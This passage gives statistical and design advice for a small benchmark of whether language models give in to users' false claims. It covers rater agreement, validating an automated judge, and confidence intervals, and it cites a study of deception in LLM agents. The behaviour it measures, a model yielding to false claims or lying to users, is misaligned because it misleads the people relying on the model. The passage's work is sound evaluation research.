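The outside help comes to about 16 hours, 12 from the panel and four from the rater. If either model gives in only two or three times, the agreement on "gives in" will be too imprecise to interpret. The easiest solution is to have the three raters label about 40 more responses from an older model that gives in more often, and to report their agreement on those separately. The older model's failures may be more obvious, so this agreement could overstate how reliable the raters are on the newer models.

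This design needs no automated judge, but if the developers later want to test 20 models, they can use the 120 labelled responses to validate one. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) shows a useful way to do this. Two annotators labelled 60 items without seeing any judge's output. The researchers developed their grading prompt on half of the items, and the annotators labelled the other half only after the prompt was final. A judge had to reach a kappa of 0.70 on both halves, and people could reject no more than 15% of the lies it reported.

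The two developers could split their labelled set in the same way, by item, so that both responses to a claim stay in the same half. They should also limit missed failures, since a judge that reports very few lies can easily meet the limit on false reports. With 60 responses in each half, a judge that barely reaches 0.70 might have a true score anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, so they should also have people label a few responses from each new model.

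The finished benchmark would support modest claims. A model that gave in on 12 of the 60 items would have a failure rate of 20%, with an interval of about 12% to 32%. A model that never gave in could still have a true failure rate of nearly 5%. If two models had different outcomes on 20 items, one would have to fail on at least 15 of them for the difference to be statistically significant, a gap of about 17 percentage points in their failure rates. With only four items in each cell, the developers shouldn't publish separate scores for combinations such as angry users with medical questions. They should also call the benchmark a test of giving in to false claims in the language they tested, and leave the word "sycophancy" out of the title.
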